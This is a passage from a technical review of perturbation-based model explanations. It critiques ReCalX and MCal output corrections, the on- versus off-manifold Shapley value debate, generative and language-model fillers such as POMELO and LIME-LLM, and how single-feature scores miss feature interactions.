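where $CE_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error for any mask. At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the second term is about 4.9. But two scores between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so their squared difference cannot exceed 4. As printed, the bound holds for any two such explanations and therefore says nothing about calibration. It stays at 4.9 even for a perfectly calibrated model, for which $\phi$ and $\phi^*$ are identical. Lowering the confidence to 50% still leaves 2.4, a typical error of about 1.5 per score. The case for ReCalX on single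 predictions therefore has to come from experiments.

### Does ReCalX improve explanations?

Decker and colleagues ranked the columns of tabular datasets by their average SHAP scores, removed the top-ranked columns and retrained the network. On a dataset about electricity prices, removing the top three columns raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original ranking. They found the same pattern on the other datasets. However, retraining shows which columns are useful to a new network, and the original network may have relied on others. ReCalX learns its temperatures from the true labels, which probably helps it find columns that predict those labels.

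An earlier workshop paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), compared explanations of 200 ImageNet photographs with the regions that people considered important. For DenseNet, ReCalX raised the rank correlation from 0.164 to 0.240 with Shapley values, but only from 0.193 to 0.210 with LIME. The share of positive importance that fell inside the box around the object also rose slightly, from 0.362 to 0.382 with Shapley values. These results are encouraging if the network recognises objects the way people do, but if it relies on the background, an accurate explanation should disagree with people.

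ReCalX also made explanations more stable when the image changed slightly, which is useful but doesn't guarantee that the explanations are correct. Sensitivity fell in all 48 comparisons of models, methods, replacements and measures, although in one it fell only from 0.777 to 0.776. For Kernel SHAP on DenseNet with black pixels as the replacement, average sensitivity fell from 1.465 to 1.125.

### MCal: restoring the original prediction

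Temperature scaling cannot correct a model's bias towards the wrong class. Suppose a model assigns a masked brain scan 70% for "healthy" and 30% for "tumour", even though the tumour is visible. "Healthy" remains the more likely class at every temperature, but adding 1.25 to the tumour logit changes the output to 40% healthy and 60% tumour.

MCal makes this kind of correction by replacing the vector of logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where the matrix $W$ can mix the logits of different classes and the vector $b$ shifts them. Sridhar and colleagues fit $W$ and $b$ on pairs of intact and masked inputs, using the model's own prediction on the intact input as the target, so they need no true labels. They recommend a separate map for each masking rate, as ReCalX uses a separate temperature for each bin. The fitting problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and each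 run took at most five seconds. The model's predictions on intact inputs may still be wrong, however well the map fits them.

The next table compares missingness bias, the shift in how often a model predicts each class, for the uncorrected model, another simple replacement (again the mean pixel value or deletion), a model retrained on masked inputs, and MCal. Lower values are better. The models are again ViTs, Llama-3.1-8B and XGBoost.

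| Data | Uncorrected | Other replacement | Retrained | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet patient data | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
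| Breast cancer measurements | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart recordings | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining was about ten times better. The comparison favours MCal, though, because it used a separate map for each of 10 or 16 masking rates, while one retrained model covered them all. Sridhar and colleagues found that a single MCal map typically did worse than retraining. The tabular replacement results are also hard to interpret because the paper describes both the uncorrected model and the alternative as using column averages, yet their values differ.

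The paper's comparison with older calibration methods is less convincing. Scaling by a single temperature leaves every predicted class unchanged, so it cannot affect this measure. Yet Sridhar and colleagues report a bias of 0.781 for it on MedMCQA, compared with 0.189 for the uncorrected model, which points to a mistake in the baseline or the table. On the breast cancer measurements, a method with a separate factor and offset for each class scored 0.108, compared with MCal's 0.00002. With only two classes, the two methods can produce the same corrections, so the difference must come from how the researchers fitted them.

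MCal also achieves a low score on this measure partly by construction. When the fit reaches its optimum, the average corrected probability of each class on the training data equals that class's share of the clean predictions, even if the logits carry no information about individual inputs. Accuracy is a better check because it depends on predicting the right class for each input. Sridhar and colleagues report that the corrected models were at least about as accurate as the uncorrected ones at all masking rates. In an earlier version of the paper, they also warned that wrong predictions on intact inputs can distort the map.

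The test of explanations has a similar problem. With MCal, the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest on brain scans preserved more of the original prediction on their own, which is better sufficiency. Removing those patches also reduced the prediction less, which the paper counts as robustness. But the size of that reduction measures comprehensiveness, which should be high for a good explanation. A correction that pulls every masked output towards the clean prediction would produce both results without improving the ranking of the patches.

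### What the corrections preserve

ReCalX does not change how the model ranks the classes for any masked input. It also preserves the information in the output, since anyone who knows the temperature can undo the correction. But perturbation-based explanations compare outputs across masks, and ReCalX can change those comparisons.

Suppose the model ignores feature B, so its logits are 2 and 0 with or without it. If removing B moves the input from a bin with temperature 1 to a bin with temperature 2, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. B now gets a leave-one-out score of 0.15, although the frozen model never used it. Each temperature is fitted to all masks of similar size, so the second bin's temperature may be higher because removing other features made the model overconfident. The problem is small for an image with 196 patches, because few removals move the input to another bin, but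 every removal does so in a table with fewer than ten columns.

MCal can change much more, including the predicted class. Its training treats every difference between the masked and clean predictions as an error, even when the prediction changed because masking removed evidence the model relied on.

In a hypothetical example, a tumour classifier relies on a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. On these scans, the tumour logit exceeds the healthy logit by 3. Blacking out the marker reduces the difference to −1 and changes the prediction to "healthy". On scans from other hospitals, the difference is −3 because they also lack subtler traces of this hospital's equipment. MCal can restore every clean prediction by adding 2 to the difference on masked scans, which turns −1 into 1 and −3 into −1. If the output for the intact scan stays the same, the marker's leave-one-out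 score, measured as the drop in tumour probability, falls from 0.95 − 0.27 = 0.68 to 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22. The correction therefore hides most of a real dependence that an auditor would want to find.

MCal can only restore information that remains in the logits. If the hospital's scans looked exactly like the others once the marker was removed, no map from the logits could tell them apart. ReCalX would keep the change of class whether or not the scans could be told apart, since a negative difference stays negative at any temperature.

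A good test would be to train a model to depend on a known marker and check whether the marker keeps its importance score after the correction. Sridhar and colleagues did not run such a test. They show brain scans on which LIME gave less importance to patches near the border after MCal, and they note that relevant features are less likely to occur there. This change is an improvement if the black squares caused the earlier scores, but it makes the explanation worse if the model actually uses the border.

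### Is it still the same model?

The correction leaves the model's weights unchanged, but LIME and SHAP now explain the model together with its correction. Sridhar and colleagues intend people to deploy the corrected classifier, in which case the explanation describes the system in use. If the correction runs only inside the explanation software, users see the uncorrected model's prediction with an explanation of the corrected model.

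Correction can also change the output for an intact input. ReCalX may change the confidence but not the predicted class. MCal's target for an intact input is the class the model already predicts, so enlarging the logits can always improve the fit, which pushes the confidence towards 100%. Despite its name, MCal does not calibrate confidence in the usual sense. Leaving intact inputs uncorrected would avoid these changes, but the explanation would then compare corrected outputs for perturbed inputs with an uncorrected output for the intact input.

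Which version of the outputs to explain depends on the question. The engineer with the dirty camera lens still needs the raw outputs. ReCalX is more suitable for asking how much evidence about the true class the model can extract from each part of the input, and MCal for asking how well one could guess the model's original prediction from its output on what remains of the input. For an audit, it makes sense to report raw and corrected scores side by side, which requires no extra queries because both corrections start from the same logits.

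### When the probabilities are not available

Both methods need a number for every class, and many APIs return only text. As a case study, Sridhar and colleagues applied MCal to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on selected MedQA questions, using the logits for the answer options. In one question about a drug's side effects, after correction, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and "pain", and less to "suprapubic", which only describes a location. Sridhar and colleagues say that experts would still need to validate the change.

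MCal needs only 20 parameters for a question with four options, but far more for open-ended text. Llama-3.1-8B chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so a full MCal matrix would have about 16 billion entries, twice the number of parameters in the model. When there are many classes, Sridhar and colleagues suggest keeping only the diagonal of the matrix, which means that each class's score is corrected without using the scores of the other classes.

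If an API returns no probabilities, one could estimate them by sampling many answers to each masked prompt. With 100 samples per prompt, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and a LIME run with 5,000 masks would take 500,000 queries.

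## Filling the gaps with realistic content

ReCalX and MCal leave the masked inputs as they are and correct the model's outputs. The alternative is to fill each gap with content consistent with the rest of the input, so that the model only receives inputs similar to its training data. Researchers have debated since 2019 whether even perfect fills would be an improvement. Real fills also contain errors, which cause further problems.

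### Two value functions

The dispute is about how the value function $f(S)$ should draw the replacement content $r$ for the removed features, $\bar S$:

$$f_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(x_{\bar S})}\,[\,m(x_S, r)\,] \qquad\qquad f_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)}\,[\,m(x_S, r)\,]$$

The off-manifold value function draws $r$ from the data without regard to $x_S$, for example by copying it from a random row of a table. The on-manifold value function draws $r$ only from content that occurs together with $x_S$. The names refer to the data manifold, the region of input space where realistic inputs lie. Many papers call the off-manifold version "marginal" or "interventional" and the on-manifold version "conditional" or "observational". A grey patch is also an off-manifold replacement, because it does not depend on what surrounds it.

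Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a tiny example. Two binary features are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1), the two value functions are:

| Features kept | $f_{\text{off}}(S)$ | $f_{\text{on}}(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
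| first | 1 | 1 |
| second | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The off-manifold and on-manifold versions differ only when the input keeps just the second feature. The off-manifold version then draws the first feature from all the data, so the model outputs 0 half the time. The on-manifold version fills in a 1 because the two features are always equal.

The off-manifold Shapley values are 0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second, which matches what the model computes. But computing them requires querying the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. The on-manifold calculation avoids both queries. Whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25, even though the model ignores the second feature.

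On-manifold leave-one-out gives both features a score of 0, even though one of them fully determines the output. Removing either feature doesn't change the output, because its value can be inferred from the other.

### The case for realistic inputs

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) built a test in which the right explanation is known. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 numbers. In 99% of the rows, every number is a noisy copy of the same hidden bit, so all 20 are near 0 or all are near 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five numbers copy the opposite bit. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, identified the outliers with 100% accuracy. These rows are outliers because their first five numbers disagree with the other 15, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless it gave those five the largest Shapley values.

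Off-manifold explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was lowest and for two thirds when it was highest. On-manifold explanations were wrong far less often. The off-manifold method fills gaps with numbers from other rows, and about half of those rows have the opposite hidden bit. A masked input therefore often mixes zeros and ones even without the five suspicious numbers, and the detector flags it as an outlier. Conditions were ideal for the on-manifold method because Frye and colleagues wrote the formula that generated the data and could draw perfect fills from it.

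Frye and colleagues also argue that if a model has learned the true probability of class $y$ for every input, then $f_{\text{on}}(S)$ equals $p(y \mid x_S)$, the best possible prediction from the kept features alone. On-manifold scores then measure how much each feature helps to predict the class. To check this, they trained a random forest to use ten yes/no answers about other drugs to predict whether someone had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and computed Shapley values from these forests' accuracies. The resulting values agreed with the original forest's on-manifold values, averaged over the dataset.

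The same result limits what on-manifold scores can reveal about a particular model. Any two models that have learned the true probabilities get the same scores, even if one relies on a feature and the other on a proxy for it. Off-manifold scores can distinguish such models, but they can also differ between models that agree on all real data, which makes it possible to manipulate the explanations so that they mislead.

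### The case for showing what the model computes

Janzing and colleagues first distinguish a property of the world from the number a program receives. Tall people tend to be heavier, but anyone can type any combination of height and weight into a model. To find out how the output depends on the height input, one sets that input and leaves the weight at its usual distribution. In causal inference this is an intervention, written $do(X_S = x_S)$, and the expected output under it equals $f_{\text{off}}(S)$. The on-manifold version instead conditions on the observed height, which also provides information about the weight, so it attributes part of the weight's effect to the height.

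On this view, running the model on the impossible input (1, 0) is a controlled experiment, and only inputs of this kind can show which of two always-equal features the model uses. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the on-manifold value function and used the off-manifold one as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the off-manifold function is the right one, and that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional distributions is a mistake.

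Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that on-manifold scores can be non-zero for features the model never uses, although people expect Shapley values to give such features zero. The uniqueness theorem guarantees a zero score only for features that never change $f(S)$, and under the on-manifold definition an unused feature can change $f(S)$ by carrying information about a used one. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the on-manifold method also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness review, such a score could lead people to believe that a model uses a feature it was required to ignore.

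Sundararajan and Najmi also found a problem with taking the conditional distribution directly from the data. Suppose every value in a patient's row is unique in the dataset, as often happens with precise measurements. Keeping any one feature then leaves only that patient's row to draw from, so $f(S)$ equals the full prediction for every non-empty $S$. The first feature added gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Averaging over similar rows avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows have to be. They prefer to take all replacements from one reference input, which guarantees that unused features score zero but requires someone to choose the reference.

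Janzing and colleagues tested their position on linear functions, where they defined a feature's correct score as its coefficient times its distance from the average. Off-manifold scores were closer to this than on-manifold ones, both on simulated data and on smartphone motion data. But for a linear function, the off-manifold Shapley value equals that quantity by definition, so this result was almost guaranteed. Linear functions also behave predictably outside the data, whereas the main worry about off-manifold queries is that neural networks do not.

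### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither side is right in general. One of their two example applications is a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, once off-manifold and once on-manifold, and then set the top features to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the off-manifold ranking, because the on-manifold ranking included correlated features that the model did not use, so changing them had no effect. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change needs scores that are true to the model.

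The other application is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The on-manifold ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the off-manifold ranking because it spread credit over each group. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment wants scores that are true to the data and cares little which gene the model kept. However, off-manifold scores did similarly well when the linear model itself spread its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the on-manifold calculation took six hours.

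The scores that the on-manifold method gives to unused features can be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, then included body mass index in the explanation as a fifth feature. Although the model did not use body mass index, it got a substantial on-manifold score because it is correlated with the features the model did use. An auditor who suspects that a model uses proxies for a protected attribute could include that attribute in the explanation in the same way. The score does not show whether the model uses the attribute directly or through a proxy, and Sundararajan and Najmi's warning applies if the reader overlooks this.

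Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between off-manifold and on-manifold values a catch-22 and count it as a reason to avoid Shapley explanations in most settings. Off-manifold values require querying the model on inputs it never learned to handle. For example, if one column of a table is the product of two others, almost every replacement breaks that relationship. On-manifold values require a model of how all the features are related, and they depend on which features appear in the explanation.

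Suppose a model outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1, and A and B are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1), A and B each get a Shapley value of 0.375. Now add a third column, C, that is an exact copy of B. The model's predictions stay the same, but the on-manifold values become 0.417 for A and 0.167 each for B and C. A has gained importance, and B and C together have less than B had alone. If B is a sensitive attribute, two audits of the same model could report different values for it because one included a redundant column.

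LIME and leave-one-out also have to fill gaps, so they face the same dilemma as Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues' conclusion would therefore count against nearly all perturbation-based explanations of correlated features. Chen and colleagues' answer is more useful because it at least gives the user a first question to ask. But both of their applications use linear models. A loan applicant assessed by a neural network would also want scores that are true to the model, but computing those scores would involve off-manifold queries, including some on inputs where the network's output may be arbitrary.

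Researchers still have not settled on one answer. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses only on-manifold values, on the grounds that off-manifold values overemphasise the model's algebraic form. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also describes the on-manifold version as standard. Sarpong and Commey recommend off-manifold values for debugging and on-manifold values for measuring how informative the features are, much as Chen and colleagues did.

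### Two compromises

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiply the model's output by the probability density $p$ of the input:

$$f(S) = m(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

The replacement $x'$ comes from a fixed reference input. Unrealistic inputs have a density near zero, so the model's behaviour on them has little effect on the value function. Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that satisfies certain axioms about the model and the data. One axiom limits how much the value function can change when the model changes only on improbable inputs.

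The drawback is that the scores now explain the product of $m$ and $p$. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an example with two independent, normally distributed features and the model $m(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model exactly. The product depends only on $x_2$, so the only feature the model uses gets a score of zero. Yeh and colleagues' own results on ImageNet photographs suggest a milder version of this problem. Removing the pixels their method ranked highest reduced the product the most, but removing those ranked highest by ordinary off-manifold scores reduced the model's output the most.

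Taufiq and colleagues' alternative, ManifoldShap, draws replacements as the off-manifold method does but discards any input that falls outside a chosen region $Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$f(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,m(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\,]$$

In practice, a classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs filters out unrealistic ones. A larger $Z$ brings the scores closer to the off-manifold values and makes them more dependent on improbable inputs.

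Taufiq and colleagues tested this on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a function that used only the first. The on-manifold method ranked the unused feature higher for more than 30% of 500 inputs, Yeh and colleagues' method did so for about 20%, ManifoldShap for 4%, and the off-manifold method for none. For a second function, which differed from the first only on very improbable inputs, the off-manifold method ranked the second feature higher for more than half of the inputs, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

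ManifoldShap is a compromise only when the features are imperfectly correlated. In the example with two always-equal features, it discards (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gives each feature 0.25, as the on-manifold method does. Yeh and colleagues' formula also gives each feature 0.25 if the reference input is (0, 0). When two features never differ in realistic data, no method that ignores unrealistic inputs can identify which one the model uses.

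### Generating the replacements

Computing on-manifold values requires sampling from $p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$ for any set $S$ of kept features, but nobody knows this distribution for photographs or text. Frye and colleagues tried two solutions. In the first, they used a variational autoencoder, a generative network that compresses inputs into a short code and reconstructs them, and added a part that infers the code from an incomplete input. In the second, they trained another network to predict the original model's output from the kept features alone, without filling in the missing ones.

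They measured the average squared difference between the estimated $f(S)$ and the model's output on the full input. On the drug survey, the lowest possible error was 0.0436. Off-manifold replacement had an error of 0.0634, the autoencoder 0.0536 and the second network 0.0441. Even with only ten yes/no features, the autoencoder closed just half of the gap between off-manifold replacement and the lowest possible error. The second network was more accurate and needed about a tenth as many model queries, but it has to be trained again for every model. Yeh and colleagues point out that a second network flexible enough to memorise its training data ends up with the same conditional distribution that gave every diabetes feature an equal score.

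Newer generators produce much more convincing images. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, put them into LIME. With a normalizing flow, a generative network that can run exactly in both directions, the procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the image into segments, as LIME does.
2. Run the flow backwards to turn the image into a code, mix this with a random code in random proportions, and run the flow forwards. The result is a different but realistic image that resembles the original.
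3. For each segment, compute a similarity between 0 and 1 from the difference in pixel values between the new image and the original.
4. Query the model on the new image and record the probability of the original class.
5. After 800 such images, fit LIME's weighted linear surrogate to the probabilities, with the similarities in place of the mask.

The diffusion version changes only the second step. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. POMELO adds noise to the original in a way that the model could exactly reverse, then removes it with a little randomness to produce a different image. Both versions change the whole picture at once, so there is no longer a mask, and the explanation describes how the output varies as a segment changes rather than what happens without the segment, as in LIME.

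Ademi and colleagues tested POMELO on a network that classifies hair colour in celebrity portraits. They measured how far images were from the training data in another network's internal representation. Real portraits scored 413, images from the flow 398 and images from the diffusion model 415. Portraits with blacked-out segments scored 717, further from the training data than a collection of unrelated small pictures, which scored 640. Black segments also biased the classifier towards "black hair", a clear case of missingness bias. Filling each segment with its average colour scored 423, almost as good as the generators, but produced less useful variation.

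POMELO's scores overlapped more with the hair regions that people had marked than ordinary LIME's did. This overlap suggests a more accurate explanation only if the classifier uses hair. Ademi and colleagues note that if every blond celebrity had blue eyes, the generator would always change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both. They consider this useful for finding spurious correlations in the data. However, the highlighting would not show that the classifier used the eyes. The always-equal features in a table cause the same ambiguity.

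### Language models as fillers

With text, a language model can write the replacement. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* describes ReAgent, a method that swaps one token at a time for plausible alternatives and measures how the probability of the next token changes. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) fills many gaps at once. It picks a mask, keeps the unmasked words exactly as they are, and prompts Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write one fluent text around them. An earlier method, LLiMe, let the language model paraphrase freely, which changes vocabulary, syntax and tone together and makes it hard to attribute a change in output to any one word.

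LIME-LLM uses 20 texts per explanation. It tells the language model to preserve the classifier's predicted label in half of them and to push the other half towards a different label. Mihaila and colleagues compared the resulting scores with the words that people had marked as important in 150 sentences. They measured agreement by ROC-AUC, which is 1 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked word and about 0.5 for a random ranking. On film reviews, LIME-LLM reached 0.681, compared with 0.439 for LLiMe and 0.665 for a gradient-based method with access to the classifier's internals. On sentences with grammatical errors, it reached 0.598.

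LIME-LLM beat LIME by 135% on the grammar task, but this implies that LIME scored about 0.25, far worse than chance, so the baseline probably had a problem other than unnatural text. A more serious concern is that the language model itself influences the explanation. The method favours masking words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the fills follow instructions about the label. The scores may therefore match human opinion partly because Claude can identify the words people find important, whatever the BERT classifier relied on. The fills are also not samples from $p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$, since that distribution does not depend on a label the experimenter has requested.

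### The costs of realistic fills

Realistic replacements take longer to generate than simple ones. Ademi and colleagues needed about 2 seconds to produce 1,000 perturbed portraits of only 64 by 64 pixels with simple replacements, 5 seconds with the flow and 35 seconds with the diffusion model. They also needed the classifier's training data, or similar data, to train the generators.

Queries are the larger computational burden when the explained model is a language model. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) puts LIME and SHAP at 100 to 1,000 calls per explained classification. Yeh and colleagues estimate that averaging over sampled fills takes 10 to 100 queries for each value of $f(S)$. Multiplying the two ranges gives 1,000 to 100,000 calls per explanation, excluding calls to the filler. LIME-LLM avoids this by using few masks and one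 fill for each, but a single unusual fill can then distort the result. For a 20-word sentence, the surrogate also has as many coefficients as LIME-LLM has texts, which leaves little data to separate the words' effects.

Errors in the generated content also affect the explanation. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, compares several replacements but leaves out in-painting, where a generative model fills the missing region. It does so because the results would depend on the choice of in-painting model. Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, measured the effect of such errors on simulated movement data for which they could calculate the correct Shapley values. Generative replacements improved the explanations only when the generator had learned the conditional distribution accurately. Their benchmark averages the possible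 fills and runs the model once on that average, whereas $f_{\text{on}}$ averages the model's outputs. An average of several realistic movements may not be realistic, so the benchmark does not fully test whether realistic inputs help.

Even a perfect filler can restore the information that the method is supposed to remove. Mihaila and colleagues call this the infilling trap. If the filler replaces "terrible" with "poor", the review stays negative, the classifier's output barely changes, and "terrible" looks unimportant. Their prompt therefore forbids synonyms for important words when the aim is to change the label. But if the rest of the review is scathing, "poor" is what a realistic fill should contain, and forbidding it moves the text away from the data manifold. Similarly, when a few segments of hair are missing from an image, an in-painting model can use the remaining hair to fill in the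 same colour.

Grouping features can help more than choosing a better replacement. Papillon and colleagues found that the quality of the explanations depended more on whether they scored body joints, time windows or combinations of the two than on which replacement they used. If the two always-equal features count as one, both value functions give the pair 0.5, and neither requires querying the model at (1, 0) or (0, 1). All the hair in a portrait or all the negative phrases in a review could be grouped in the same way, if someone can identify the group in advance. The group's score does not show which member the model used, and finding that out still requires separating features that are never separate in the data.

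## What single-feature scores miss when features interact

Single-feature scores cannot reproduce a model's outputs if the features interact, even when every masked input is realistic. Models that combine features in opposite ways can also get identical scores.

### AND, OR and XOR

Three models each take two features, A and B, and output 0 or 1. The AND model outputs 1 only if both features are present, the OR model if at least one is, and the XOR model if exactly one is. The table shows the scores for the input in which both features are present.

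| | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only A, or only B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out score of each feature | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the AND model, feature A adds nothing if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. In the OR model, it adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. The average is 0.5 in both models, so the Shapley values are the same for a model that needs both features and a model that needs only one.

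The difference can matter a lot in practice. Suppose an output of 1 means that a bank rejects a loan application, A is a low income and B is a large debt. An applicant with both problems could get the loan by fixing either one under the AND model, but would have to fix both under the OR model.

Leave-one-out gives the three models different scores, but the scores are easy to misread. A film review might contain both "terrible" and "a waste of money", and either might be enough for a classifier to label it negative. Removing only one then changes nothing, so both look unimportant. In the XOR model, both features get a score of −1, although each raises the output when the other is absent.

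A theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1963 explains the Shapley values. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) applies it to neural networks. The effect of a set of features is its value $f$ minus the effects of all its smaller subsets. In the AND model, the pair has an effect of 1 and the single features have none. In the OR model, A and B have effects of 1 each and the pair has an effect of −1, because the second feature adds nothing once the first is present. In the XOR model, the pair's effect is −2. Shapley values split each effect equally among the features involved, so A gets its own effect plus half of the pair's. Leave-one-out gives A its own effect plus all of the pair's.

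Comparing leave-one-out scores with Shapley values is therefore a simple check for interactions. The two are equal whenever the features' effects add, so a gap larger than the sampling error shows that features interact. Sarpong and Commey maintain that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods share several choices, including how they sample perturbations. That condition is too strict here, because leave-one-out and Shapley values weight the masks very differently and a gap between them still reveals interactions. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence that features don't interact, because interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

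The equal split can also be misleading when features have numerical values. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of a model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with independent features that average zero. For the input (1, 1, 1), all three Shapley values are 1, but changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ affects the output twice as much as changing $x_1$. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies such features together, each gets an equal share of the output whatever its value. If the features are 0.1, 10 and 6, their product is 6 and each gets 2. The split is equal because replacing any one of the features makes the average product zero, which makes the value function an AND.

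### Fourier coefficients

Fourier coefficients describe a value function completely and separate what single features do from what combinations do. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, define one coefficient for every set of features $T$:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{S \subseteq D} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S)$$

The sum runs over all $2^d$ masks. A mask counts positively if it keeps an even number of the features in $T$ and negatively if it keeps an odd number. $F(\varnothing)$ is the average output over all masks. For a single feature, the coefficient is half the difference between the average output without the feature and the average output with it, so it is negative if the feature tends to raise the output. For a pair, it is half the difference between the average output over masks that keep both features or neither and the average output over masks that keep exactly one.

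| Coefficient | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, $F(\varnothing)$ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A alone, and B alone | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| The pair | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Apart from the constant, AND and OR differ only in the sign of the pair coefficient. A conversion formula in the same paper shows why Shapley values are blind to this difference:

$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T \ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

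The sum includes only sets with an odd number of features, so changing all of a model's pair coefficients would not change any Shapley value, however many features the model has.

### How the loss grows with order

Fourier coefficients also make it possible to calculate how much an additive surrogate loses. If all masks count equally, the variance of $f(S)$ is the sum of the squares of all the coefficients except the constant. The best additive surrogate keeps the constant and the single-feature coefficients and drops the rest. The share of the variance it explains is therefore

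$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_i F(\{i\})^2}{\sum_{T \neq \varnothing} F(T)^2}$$

An AND of $d$ features outputs 1 for the full mask and 0 for every other mask. The sum that defines $F(T)$ then has only one non-zero term, so every coefficient is either $1/2^d$ or $-1/2^d$. There are $2^d - 1$ coefficients besides the constant, all of the same size, and $d$ of them belong to single features. This gives

$$R^2 = \frac{d}{2^d - 1}$$

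| Features in the AND | Variance explained | Surrogate's output for the intact input (correct value: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 |

The percentages are the same for an OR, and for an XOR of two features the best additive surrogate explains nothing at all.

Weighting the masks differently moves the error but doesn't remove it. Kernel SHAP has to match the output for the intact input, so it gives each feature in an AND of ten a score of 0.1. Used as a surrogate, these scores predict that the output falls to 0.9 when one feature is missing, but it actually falls to 0. Leave-one-out predicts this drop correctly by giving each feature a score of 1, but its scores then predict an output of −1 when two features are missing, while the actual output is still 0.

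A pure AND of many features is close to a worst case for single-feature scores, and real models mix interactions of different orders. Suppose each of five features adds 0.1 to the output and having all five adds another 0.5. The best additive surrogate explains 77% of the variance, even though half of the output for the intact input comes from the five-way interaction. Each feature has a Shapley value of 0.2. Subtracting one such value from the full output of 1.0 gives 0.8, but removing one feature actually reduces the output to 0.4.

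### Tests on models with known contributions

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested explanation methods on models whose correct explanations they could calculate. They generated 2,000 formulas with 2 to 1,024 input features. Each formula was a sum of terms, and a term could combine up to three features. The correct contribution of a term is its value. Because LIME and SHAP score features rather than terms, the researchers added up the scores of all features linked by shared terms and compared the total with the correct one.

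All five methods tested got worse as the number of features and the number and order of interactions increased. SHAP did best, and it produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, compared with 39% for LIME, which often perturbed inputs to values where the formula had no valid output.

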